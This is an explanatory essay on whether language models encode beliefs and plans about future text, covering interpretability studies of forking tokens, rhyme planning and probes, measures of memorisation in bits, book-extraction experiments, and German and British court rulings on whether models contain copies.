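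Models trained on ordinary text also encode beliefs about a source, at least when the source is simple. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The hidden states lay along smooth curves that tracked the average and spread of the numbers. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions soon centred on the new value but stayed too spread out for about 300 tokens.

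Sarfati and colleagues also tried to steer the predictions from 300 to 500. Moving the hidden state in a straight line towards the state for 700 made the predictions far too spread out, while moving it along the curve largely preserved their spread. The position on the curve therefore influences the output, although a list of random numbers has a much simpler cause than a paragraph of prose.

Nobody knows the correct beliefs for real prose, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for the shape they are expected to form. He found 13 groups of features whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or tetrahedron. If a group encodes a belief, the position within the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature. Five groups passed this test, while none of three randomly assembled groups did.

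Steering supported the same reading in only one of the five, which appeared to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. It scored 0.42 on steering, but a random group scored 0.36. Its predictive advantage also held only near the corners of the triangle, whereas a model unsure between two persons should be somewhere between the corners. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they are weak evidence that models track beliefs about ordinary prose in this form.

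### Reading later words from one vector

Researchers can test whether a hidden state contains information about later words without knowing the correct belief. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) did this with the model GPT-J-6B, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The paper tested whether "York" can already be predicted from the hidden state at "in".

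Two of their methods use linear maps. One predicts a later final-layer hidden state, which the output matrix converts into a token, and the other predicts the later token directly. The other two methods insert the hidden state into an unrelated prompt and let the model continue. That prompt is either a fixed phrase, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", or a sequence of ten vectors trained to make the model output the later tokens. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test positions where each method, at its best layer, matched GPT-J's own top prediction.

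| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Linear map to token | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

For later tokens, the trained prompt was more than twice as accurate as a baseline that guesses each token from the one before it. But both transplant methods also receive the tokens in between, so they predict "York" with "New" already in place. This may be why their accuracy doesn't fall steadily with distance. The linear maps don't receive those tokens, so their decline from almost 30% to about 15% better indicates what can easily be read from the single vector. Even these figures may overstate accuracy, because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

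In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model's hidden states to improve a hidden Markov model of natural text. On its own, the Markov model gave almost the same predictions after "they fired the coach after just one" as it did when "employee" replaced "coach". They then trained a small network to turn the language model's hidden state into starting probabilities for the Markov model's modes. "Season" and "game" became more likely after "coach", and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell by 10% to 15%. The hidden state can thus be turned into useful probabilities for what follows, although the modes belong to the Markov model and need not match anything the language model represents.

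### How much one vector can express

Even a perfect belief state has to pass through the output matrix to affect the next token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) identified a limit at this step. In an extreme case, the hidden state is a single number, h, and the vocabulary has three words. Each word's score is h times a fixed number for that word.

Suppose that in one context cat, dog and fox should have probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1. Cat is then twice as likely as dog, and dog twice as likely as fox, so the fixed numbers for the three words must be evenly spaced. This makes the ratio of cat to dog equal the ratio of dog to fox for every value of h, so the model can never produce 2:1:1 in another context.

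The same argument applies to larger models. The scores form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. If the hidden state has D numbers, the table is the product of a matrix with D columns and a matrix with D rows. Its rank is therefore at most D, which means that every row is a weighted sum of the same D rows. GPT-J has 4,096 numbers per hidden state and 50,400 tokens. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) restates the theorem that the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context if the table of true log-probabilities has a rank above D + 1.

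*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that, even with this limit, two numbers per hidden state are enough to rank the correct token first and give it almost exactly the right probability, for a vocabulary of any size. The errors are in the probabilities of the other tokens. Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow output layer does more harm during training, when it blocks 95% to 99% of the correction signal (measured by its size) from reaching the layers below.

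*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested how much the limit matters for real text by fitting a table of rank 2,560, the width of one of the models in the study, to the observed next-token frequencies in about 84,000 contexts. The table matched those frequencies much more closely than even the largest trained model did. The width of the vector was therefore not the main difficulty for these contexts, though a table covering all of the training text might need a higher rank.

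The softmax bottleneck concerns one token at a time, whereas a belief state has to cover whole continuations. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, therefore built larger tables from several language models. Each row is a past, each column pairs a possible future passage with a token that might follow it, and each entry is the model's score for that token. They found that low-rank tables approximate these well, even as they added more pasts and futures. A short vector for each past is thus enough to estimate the model's predictions along many futures. The softmax bottleneck doesn't imply this result, and an untrained model did not show the pattern.

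Golowich and colleagues also used the pattern to generate text. They expressed a prompt as a weighted combination of other prompts, some of them only scrambled words, and combined the model's scores for those prompts to choose each new token. The text was coherent and clearly drew on the original prompt, even though the model did not process that prompt during generation. This is stronger evidence from natural text than the search for triangles in Gemma. But the method uses only the model's outputs, so it shows that a compact summary of the past exists without showing that any one hidden state contains it.

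## How one state leads to many texts

The hidden states at the end of a prompt determine the probability of every continuation, but each run of the model produces only one. Once two runs draw different tokens, their later hidden states differ, and so do the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

Most of these differences affect only the wording. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) argues that a few tokens, called forking tokens, matter far more, because drawing a likely alternative at that point would lead to a very different outcome. For example, a model asked for the British head of state might first write the current year. If it draws "2021", the sensible conclusion is Queen Elizabeth, and if it draws "2024", King Charles. Both answers follow equally well from the year the model wrote, but the first is outdated.

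### Measuring where a text forks

Bigelow and colleagues find such tokens with a method called Forking Paths Analysis. It needs only a model's outputs and token probabilities, not its hidden states, so they could apply it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old.

The method starts from one complete answer, the base path, which the model writes by greedy decoding. At each position, the researchers list up to ten tokens that had at least a 5% probability of being drawn there. For each one, they cut the base path off just before that position, add the token and have the model finish the answer 30 times. A second model then extracts the final answer from each finished text.

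The results give an outcome distribution for each position, which is the share of continuations from there that end in each possible final answer. For an answer a at position t:

share of a at t = sum over tokens w of (probability of w × share of a among the continuations after w)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model is about to name an actress and draws "Mia" with probability 0.6 or "Robin" with probability 0.4. If 90% of the continuations after "Mia" end in the answer Mia Sara, and 5% of those after "Robin" do, her share is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. Once the text contains "Mia", her share jumps to 0.9. (Bigelow and colleagues also weight each continuation by its own probability. This favours likely texts more than a plain count would, because likely texts already turn up more often in the sample.)

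In the last step, the researchers look for sudden jumps in the outcome distribution. They measure how far the distribution at each position is from the one at the start, which gives one curve for the whole answer. They then use a statistical model to fit straight segments to the curve and estimate the change points, where one segment ends and the next begins. They count an answer as having at least one change point if this is more than nine times as probable under the statistical model as having none.

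Each base path takes about a million tokens of resampling, so the study covered only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Change points appeared in 63% of answers on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% on multiple-choice knowledge questions, 32% on questions that combine several facts, and none on simple coin-flip puzzles.

One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer until the 34th token of the base path. The model then wrote that the actress was Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and the distribution of final answers shifted almost entirely to her. A few words later, the model also credited her with a film she did not appear in. The same answer would have scored about 40% for confidence at its first token and nearly 100% at its last, mainly because the model was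 continuing consistently from its own mistake.

Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most common answer. In this example, it led to Mia Sara, although random continuations from the start most often ended in Robin Tunney.

In a physics question, the model set up an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct answer, but then wrote 9.8. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The model may have written 9.8 because that figure is strongly associated with gravity at the Earth's surface, much as "Chicago" can displace "Honolulu". A seemingly trivial choice of token can also change the answer. In one arithmetic problem, the leading answer switched between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". Both answers were wrong, although the correct one, 21, had been the most probable at the start.

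Small risks add up over a long answer. If 30 tokens each carry a 5% chance of a switch to a different outcome, only about 21% of runs will avoid a switch. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that a run along the base path reaches the end without a switch 13% to 33% of the time on average, depending on the task. Some of the switches may be noise, since each comparison uses 30 continuations per token. Even for the coin-flip puzzles, which had no change points, the estimated chance of finishing without a switch was only 20%.

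### Probable, decodable or weighed

Someone who says "hole" instead of "hotel" while telling a story will usually correct the slip, but a language model might continue with a story about a hole. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that people may form an intention before they speak, while models determine the content token by token. Forks alone can't establish that models work this way, because a model that had prepared two endings would also fork at the token where sampling favoured one of them.

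Resampling shows that an unwritten continuation had some probability. This doesn't show that the model represented the continuation, because a loaded die also gives each face a probability without representing the faces that don't come up. It takes separate evidence to show that an alternative can be decoded from the hidden states before the model writes anything that rules it out. The claim that the model weighs its alternatives is stronger, because it means that the model represents more than one, compares them, and writes different text as a result.

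### Predicting the outcome from a hidden state

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked inside Llama-3.2 3B Instruct for signs of other continuations it could have written. In one question, they asked for the profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 makes a 10% profit. The model correctly worked out that the book had cost 25.00, which makes the answer a 3% profit. It then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss as follows" and ended with a 3% loss. Forking Paths Analysis identified "loss" as the fork, the point where the possible continuations diverged.

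The researchers tried to steer the model back to the correct answer from different positions in the text. They built the steering vector from 500 texts that ended in that answer and 500 that ended in another. They added the vector at a chosen position and at every token the model generated afterwards, then measured how much more often the model reached the correct answer with steering than without it.

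Steering worked fairly well up to the word "loss" and hardly at all after it. Across positions in the text, its success had a correlation of 0.57 with the probability the model already assigned to the correct answer, both on logarithmic scales. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. However, they tested only four examples, and neighbouring positions in one text are far from independent. The commitment may also lie in the text rather than in the hidden states. Once "loss" is written, every later position can attend to it, and the steering vector has to counteract its influence.

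They also trained a linear probe to predict the whole outcome distribution from a single hidden state. They scored it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted distribution matches the measured one and grows as the two differ more. To test how well the text alone predicts the distribution, they trained a second probe on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, as it processed the same text.

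| Basis of the prediction | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |
| Gemma's hidden states for the same text | 0.19 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |

A probe can therefore decode Llama's outcome distribution from its hidden states. But using Gemma's states to predict the same distribution gives about nine-tenths of the improvement over always naming the most common answer, so most of the information the probe uses is available to any competent reader of the text. The remaining gap may reflect something specific to Llama, or only that the larger model encodes the text better. The figures come from ten questions, and the researchers tested the probes on held-out token positions, where the correct prediction is often close to the one for a neighbouring token.

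### Valid routes that the model does not take

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find a route between two fixed nodes of a network, given its connections in random order. Each network had two valid routes, such as "1 11 8 2" and "1 17 13 2", and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. If the model writes one valid route, its hidden states for the prompt might still contain information about the other.

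They measured this with mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = sum over all pairs (a, b) of p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))]

If A and B are independent, p(a, b) equals p(a) × p(b), so every logarithm and the total are 0. If A and B are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and always match, the total is log 2, or one bit.

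These probabilities are impractical to estimate for thousands of long vectors, so the researchers trained one autoencoder to compress all the hidden states for a prompt into one code from a fixed list, and another to do the same for a route. Counting how often each pair of codes occurs together gives the probabilities for the formula. Using only cases that the model solved, the researchers then divided the information that the prompt's code shares with the unchosen valid route by the information it shares with the decoy. They treat a ratio above 1 as evidence of branch awareness.

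The table gives the average ratios for models trained in the usual way and for models trained to predict several tokens at once. Route lengths include the start and the goal.

| Training | Route length | Unchosen route ÷ decoy | Routes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 4 nodes | 7.60 | 92% |
| Next token | 6 nodes | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 4 nodes | 6.29 | 88% |
| Several tokens | 6 nodes | 1.82 | 85% |

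On short routes, the hidden states share 7.6 times as much information with the unchosen valid route as with the decoy, but on long routes the ratio falls to 1.45. These are ratios, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caution against treating the absolute values as a measure of planning.

The decoy's nodes are in the prompt too, so it guards against the trivial explanation that appearing in the prompt is enough to produce the result. But to find a route, a model must work out which nodes connect to the goal, and that work may mark the nodes of both valid routes, whichever one the model then writes. On the short task, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, which fits this explanation because it resembles working backwards from the goal. The information about the unchosen route could therefore be left over from the search, without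 that route ever having competed with the chosen one.

### When a probe works out the alternative for itself

*Before the Choice* (Sion, preprint, November 2026) shows how easily a probe can seem to find an unchosen path. Gemma-4-31B-it read descriptions of small networks with two possible first moves, A and B, and had to name the better one. Sion trained a probe on the model's hidden state just before the answer to pick out, from six candidates, the second state on the branch the model did not choose. The networks came in pairs that differed on the unchosen branch, and the probe scored only if it was right about both.

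Sion preregistered the method and the criterion for success for this test. The probe failed, getting 2.0% of 293 pairs right, when random guessing would get about 2.8%. A baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5% right.

We can conclude little about Gemma from this failure, because follow-up checks showed that the probe could barely identify labels printed in the prompt. The probe had represented each candidate by the label's starting vector, which contains no context. Sion then replaced these vectors with the hidden states that Gemma computed while processing each label, and the new probe identified the unchosen state in 68.8% of pairs.

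This apparent success was just as hard to interpret. The networks had only two states at the second step, one on each branch, so knowing the chosen state was enough to identify the other. A control that worked out the chosen state and picked the other scored 81.8%, higher than the probe. An earlier version of the task had an even simpler leak, because in all 300 pilot networks the state that the probe had to find was the one with the lowest reward printed in the prompt.

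Sion therefore built pairs of networks in which neither shortcut works. The two networks in a pair differed only in which unchosen state led on to a reward. The model's choice, the candidate labels and the hidden states for those labels were the same in both. The probe was then right 52.1% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected by chance. The same probe identified a state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates 88.6% of the time, so it could detect some states. When the changed rules came before the labels in the prompt, so that the labels' hidden states could reflect them, accuracy on the unchosen branch rose to 70.3%. Sion treats these follow-ups as exploratory and does not conclude that Gemma lacks representations of unchosen paths.

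The reconstruction objection also applies to the earlier results. Gemma-2's success at predicting Llama's outcomes shows how much a probe can reconstruct from the text alone. In the route-finding task, a probe can't tell the unchosen valid route from the decoy by elimination, but the prompt still contains enough information to work out both valid routes. Better decoding would not show whether a model uses an alternative, so other researchers have turned to steering and patching.

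### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Rhyming couplets suit such experiments because the first line limits which words can end the second. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.

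When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, with different words before it. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" earlier in the line. In 25 other poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, a second line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot couplet, the same kind of intervention had an effect only at the line break.

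This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give. Two candidate words were present before the model wrote either, and weakening one led it to write the other. This doesn't show that the model compared the lines each word would lead to, because it may simply have used the word whose feature was more active. It is also unclear how common the mechanism is, since Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

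Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which translates a hidden state into words and back. Its explanation of the state at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two versions, as they did when they changed "reward" to "penalty". One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

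The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the edit changed the planned word without leaving a coherent plan for the couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may have more influence at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the translation may not fully preserve it.

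### Models that encode a rhyme without using it

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the rhyme information that can be decoded from their hidden states. In the largest models they tested from three open families, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, a linear probe could decode the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma, up to 63% of second lines then took the new rhyme, though this estimate comes from five pairs of prompts and has a plausible range of 48% to 78%. In Qwen and Llama, the replacement had almost no effect. Those two models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line while writing the second, so they make little use of the rhyme information at the line break.

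In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in all 23 open models they tested, some with only a billion parameters. They steered a single token at the end of the first line towards another rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, this changed the next line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check whether the earlier words in that line prepared the rhyme, they removed the first line and the final word, then had the model fill in the ending again. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, even though the prompt no longer included a line to rhyme with.

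In most of these models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line. Changing the hidden state there is much like changing the word itself, so we would expect a different rhyme even without a stored plan. The refilling test is better evidence of planning, because it shows that the model's own wording had been leading towards the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They say a model plans a word only if an internal representation of that word causes the model both to write it later and to write earlier text that prepares for it. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model met this standard over a very short distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" led it to write "an" rather than "a", and suppressing those features made "an" less likely. In couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified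 a rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the rhyme shaped the words before it.

The two papers may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme in Gemma2 9B to two attention heads, which attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. These heads significantly affect the next token at only a few positions, usually near the end of the line, so the model may plan only the last few words.

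## In what sense a model stores its continuations

When a model encodes a rhyme word at a line break, it represents part of a text it has not yet written, but the encoding lasts only as long as the run. The parameters persist, and together with the prompt they determine the probability of every continuation. That does not by itself mean that the model stores every text it could write, true or fabricated, or that it invents by retrieving the wrong one.

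### Why a probability is not a copy

The argument is that a language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability, that a model contains anything to which it gives a probability, and that the model therefore contains every continuation.

Softmax uses exponentials, which are always above zero, so every token gets some probability, and so does every string unless the sampling method rules it out. Many operators use top-k sampling, which draws only from a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens and so rules out most strings, but they could switch it off.

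A model can assign a probability to a text without containing it. For example, a short program could ignore its prompt and draw each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible strings of 100 tokens, and the program gives each one a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. One of those strings is the opening of George Orwell's *1984*, even though nobody put the novel into the program. To pick that opening out of the program's output, someone would already have to know it.

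A trained model gives some continuations much higher probabilities than others. If this is the reason for saying that it stores a continuation, then the size of the probability matters, and merely having a probability does not show that the continuation is stored.

### How many bits it takes to pick out a text

Information theory converts a probability into the number of bits needed to pick a text out:

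bits = −log₂(probability of the text, given the prompt)

One bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose two people have the same model and prompt, and one wants to send the other a particular continuation. With a method called arithmetic coding, the sender needs to transmit only about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gives that continuation. The receiver can reconstruct the text from those bits using the model and the prompt. When a model samples a text, random draws take the place of the sender's message. The more bits a text requires, the more of it the draws have supplied, rather than the model and the prompt.

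| Probability of each token | Probability of all 100 tokens | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 332 |
| 0.00001 (even draw) | 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ | 1,661 |

At a probability of 0.99 per token, more than one run in three produces the whole text, so the model clearly stores it in some form. At 0.1 per token, the model still contributes a good deal by narrowing the options to something like readable prose. Selecting the text then takes 332 bits, compared with 1,661 if all tokens were equally likely. But the draws have to select one text from the equivalent of 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones.

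A low count does not prove storage, however. If a user pastes in a paragraph and asks for it back, the model will repeat it with near certainty because the paragraph is in the prompt. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about text that follows from a general skill. A model may answer "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with all 31 correct digits because it saw them in training or because it can do the arithmetic.

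To separate the two, they compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the language. In their experiments on ordinary text, this is a larger model trained on much more data. The memorised part of a text is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond the reference:

memorised bits = log₂(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference)

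If the reference model predicts a passage at least as well as the trained model, the result is set to zero. A 100-token passage counts as about 331 memorised bits if the trained model gives each token a probability of 0.99 and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.1. If both models give each token a probability of 0.99, as they might with a list of consecutive numbers, the passage counts as zero bits.

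Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the prompt and the parameters together determine exactly one continuation, even when several tokens have similar probabilities at each step. But determining a continuation isn't the same as storing it. A pocket calculator determines the product of any two numbers it can display without containing a table of products. Similarly, greedy decoding can produce the same made-up biography word for word every time, although that biography didn't exist anywhere before the first run.

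### How much fits in the parameters

Morris and colleagues also measured how much a model can memorise in total. They trained small transformers on strings of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction must come from memorising the strings. The amount of information in such a dataset is known exactly, and subtracting the bits still needed to encode it with the trained model gives the amount memorised.

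As the dataset grew, the amount the model stored rose and then levelled off. The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for those with 32-bit parameters. The paper's headline figure is about 3.6. Doubling the size of each parameter thus increased the model's capacity by less than a tenth.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is enough to store about 17 million random strings of 100 tokens, out of 10⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. The models behind those averages had at most about seven million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, but no plausible correction would bring the capacity anywhere near 10⁵⁰⁰ strings.

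There are too many possible continuations for a model to store each one separately. A short rule could still generate them all, such as a counter that runs through every combination of tokens. But to get a particular string from the counter, a user has to give its position in the sequence, which on average takes about as many bits as the string itself, so the counter doesn't make the string any easier to specify.

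Other experiments give different capacities. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers trained on random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 figure with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts. It also cites a calculation that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The capacity evidently depends on what a model has to memorise and how long it trains.

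By any of these figures, a large model can't store its training text in full. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with eight billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about one five-hundredth of a bit per token. When they trained models on real text, memorisation of particular samples rose until the models' capacity was full, then fell with still more data as the models came to rely on patterns that many texts share.

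### Whole books in open models

Although the average is one five-hundredth of a bit per token, a few texts could take up far more than that. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for such texts in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training.

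The researchers cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to the next 50. One run over the passage yields all of these probabilities, so they didn't need to sample any text. They counted a passage as extracted if the model would reproduce the second half word for word at least once in 1,000 tries.

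A threshold of one in 1,000 is strict for a 50-token passage, because the tokens have to average about 87% probability each. The threshold equals 10 bits for the whole passage, compared with about 830 if every token were equally likely. Llama 1 30B gave one passage of *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 35%, or 1.5 bits.

The table gives the share of two novels that lies within at least one extracted half-passage, at three stricter thresholds.

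| Model | Book | At least 1% (6.6 bits) | At least 10% (3.3 bits) | At least 50% (1 bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
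| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Both novels are in Books3, which was part of the training data for all three models. Yet the same training process led Llama 3.1 70B to memorise almost all of one and almost none of the other. Averages hide this difference. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but effectively all of *1984*. Cooper and colleagues had suspected that popular books would be memorised more, since other sources quote and duplicate them.

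To test whether a fluent model could simply guess the next 50 tokens, the researchers ran Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage passed the threshold. In one of these novels, the closest to a chance match among about 62,000 passages would still have needed more than 50 bits. The researchers also tested Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays from Books3. It reproduced only widely copied quotations, including some from the King James Bible.

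I would not conclude from the coverage figures that a user could get the model to output the novel, because each test supplies 50 tokens of the genuine text.

Extracting the book this way requires already having a copy, so Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, without random sampling. It produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book. The prompt was too short to contain the novel, so the text must have come from the model's parameters.

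A failed extraction is weaker evidence about what a model stores than a successful one. Longer prompts extracted more text from the books the models had trained on, so a passage that can't be extracted with a 50-token prompt may be extractable with a 400-token one. The gains shrank as the prompts grew, and many passages never passed the threshold for extraction.

### Texts, facts, patterns and possibilities

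*Harry Potter* is an unusual case because most of what a model writes is not a copy of any text. Much of it still depends on what the parameters store.

| What the parameters hold | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A text, word for word | *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B | Almost nothing |
| A fact | Barack Obama's birthplace | The wording |
| A general pattern | A sentence about a birthplace needs a city | Which city |
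| Nothing specific | 100 unrelated tokens | Almost everything |

For facts, counting the bits needed to specify one exact sentence is misleading. Suppose a model always gives Honolulu as Obama's birthplace but chooses evenly among 1,024 ways of phrasing it. Specifying any one sentence then takes 10 bits, although the city is the same in all of them. It makes more sense to use the probability of the answer, summed over all its phrasings, which an outcome distribution estimates. How the parameters store such a fact and how the model retrieves it are separate questions from whether the parameters store any sentence that states it.

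The guess that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland comes from patterns the model learned, and it was only a possible continuation until the model produced it. The false answer that Obama was born in Chicago draws on an association between him and the city that the parameters do store. The model doesn't have to store either falsehood as a complete statement.

### A compressed archive or a simulator

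People often describe a language model as a lossy compression of its training text, like a JPEG image, which saves space by discarding detail. The comparison has a sound basis, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it, and the parameters take up far less space than the training data. A decoder has to fill in the missing details with something plausible, much as a model writes a fluent but wrong date.

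A JPEG file loses detail across the whole picture, whereas Llama 3.1 70B kept nearly all of one novel and hardly any of another. A JPEG file also decodes to a single image, while a model returns different texts for different prompts and random draws. Some of these texts are about people who never appeared in its training data, so they can't be blurred versions of an original.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, likens a language model to the laws of physics, which govern how any situation develops without containing a list of everything that happens. In this view, the model simulates the characters in the text, including a helpful assistant, and can simulate a great many of them.

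Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds developed a related view in *Role play with large language models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object first. A model may generate text saying it has done so, but if the user regenerates its final answer, the new answer may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies just as well. Shanahan and his colleagues describe the model as maintaining a superposition of characters that narrows as the conversation goes on.

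If eight objects still fit the earlier answers and are equally likely, the last draw supplies the three bits that determine which object the model "had in mind". "Superposition" here means a probability distribution over possible characters, much like a belief state. We can't tell from the game alone whether the hidden states represent each candidate object individually.

The simulator picture suits open-ended text, where random sampling strongly affects what the model writes. It is less helpful when Llama 3.1 70B is given the opening of *Harry Potter*, because the continuation is then almost fixed. The compression picture works best in that case and worst in the game of twenty questions.

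### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a trained model contains copies of protected works.

The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The Munich Regional Court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), records that the lyrics were in the training data. The chatbot produced them without searching the web when GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions, such as what the words of a given song were.

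OpenAI argued that no identifiable set of data in the model embodied the lyrics. It said that the parameters do not represent any particular text, and that a sequence of words has a probability only when the model processes a suitable prompt. The court held that memorisation in the model was a reproduction under German copyright law. It reasoned that a work can be fixed in the parameters even if nobody can point to a separate block of data that holds it, and that it is enough that someone can make the work perceptible indirectly.

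On the technical point, the court had the better argument. The hidden states for a prompt do not exist until someone enters it, but the parameters already determine what probability each lyric would have. The prompts did not contain the lyrics and the model had no web access, so the lyrics came either from the parameters or from chance. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. A passage quoted by the legal news site Mondaq says the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". If each token had a probability of 99%, encoding 100 of them using the model's probabilities would take about 1.5 bits.

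German legal scholars are divided. Förster (2026), a law professor, cites one colleague who finds the core of the ruling convincing and another who objects that parameters do not represent any particular work. OpenAI's appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). By then the same Munich court had also ruled against the music generator Suno, though that judgment is not yet final. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared Suno's model to a JPEG or MP3 file.

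The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). The remaining question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that someone had brought into the country, and the High Court held that it was not. Its central finding was that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

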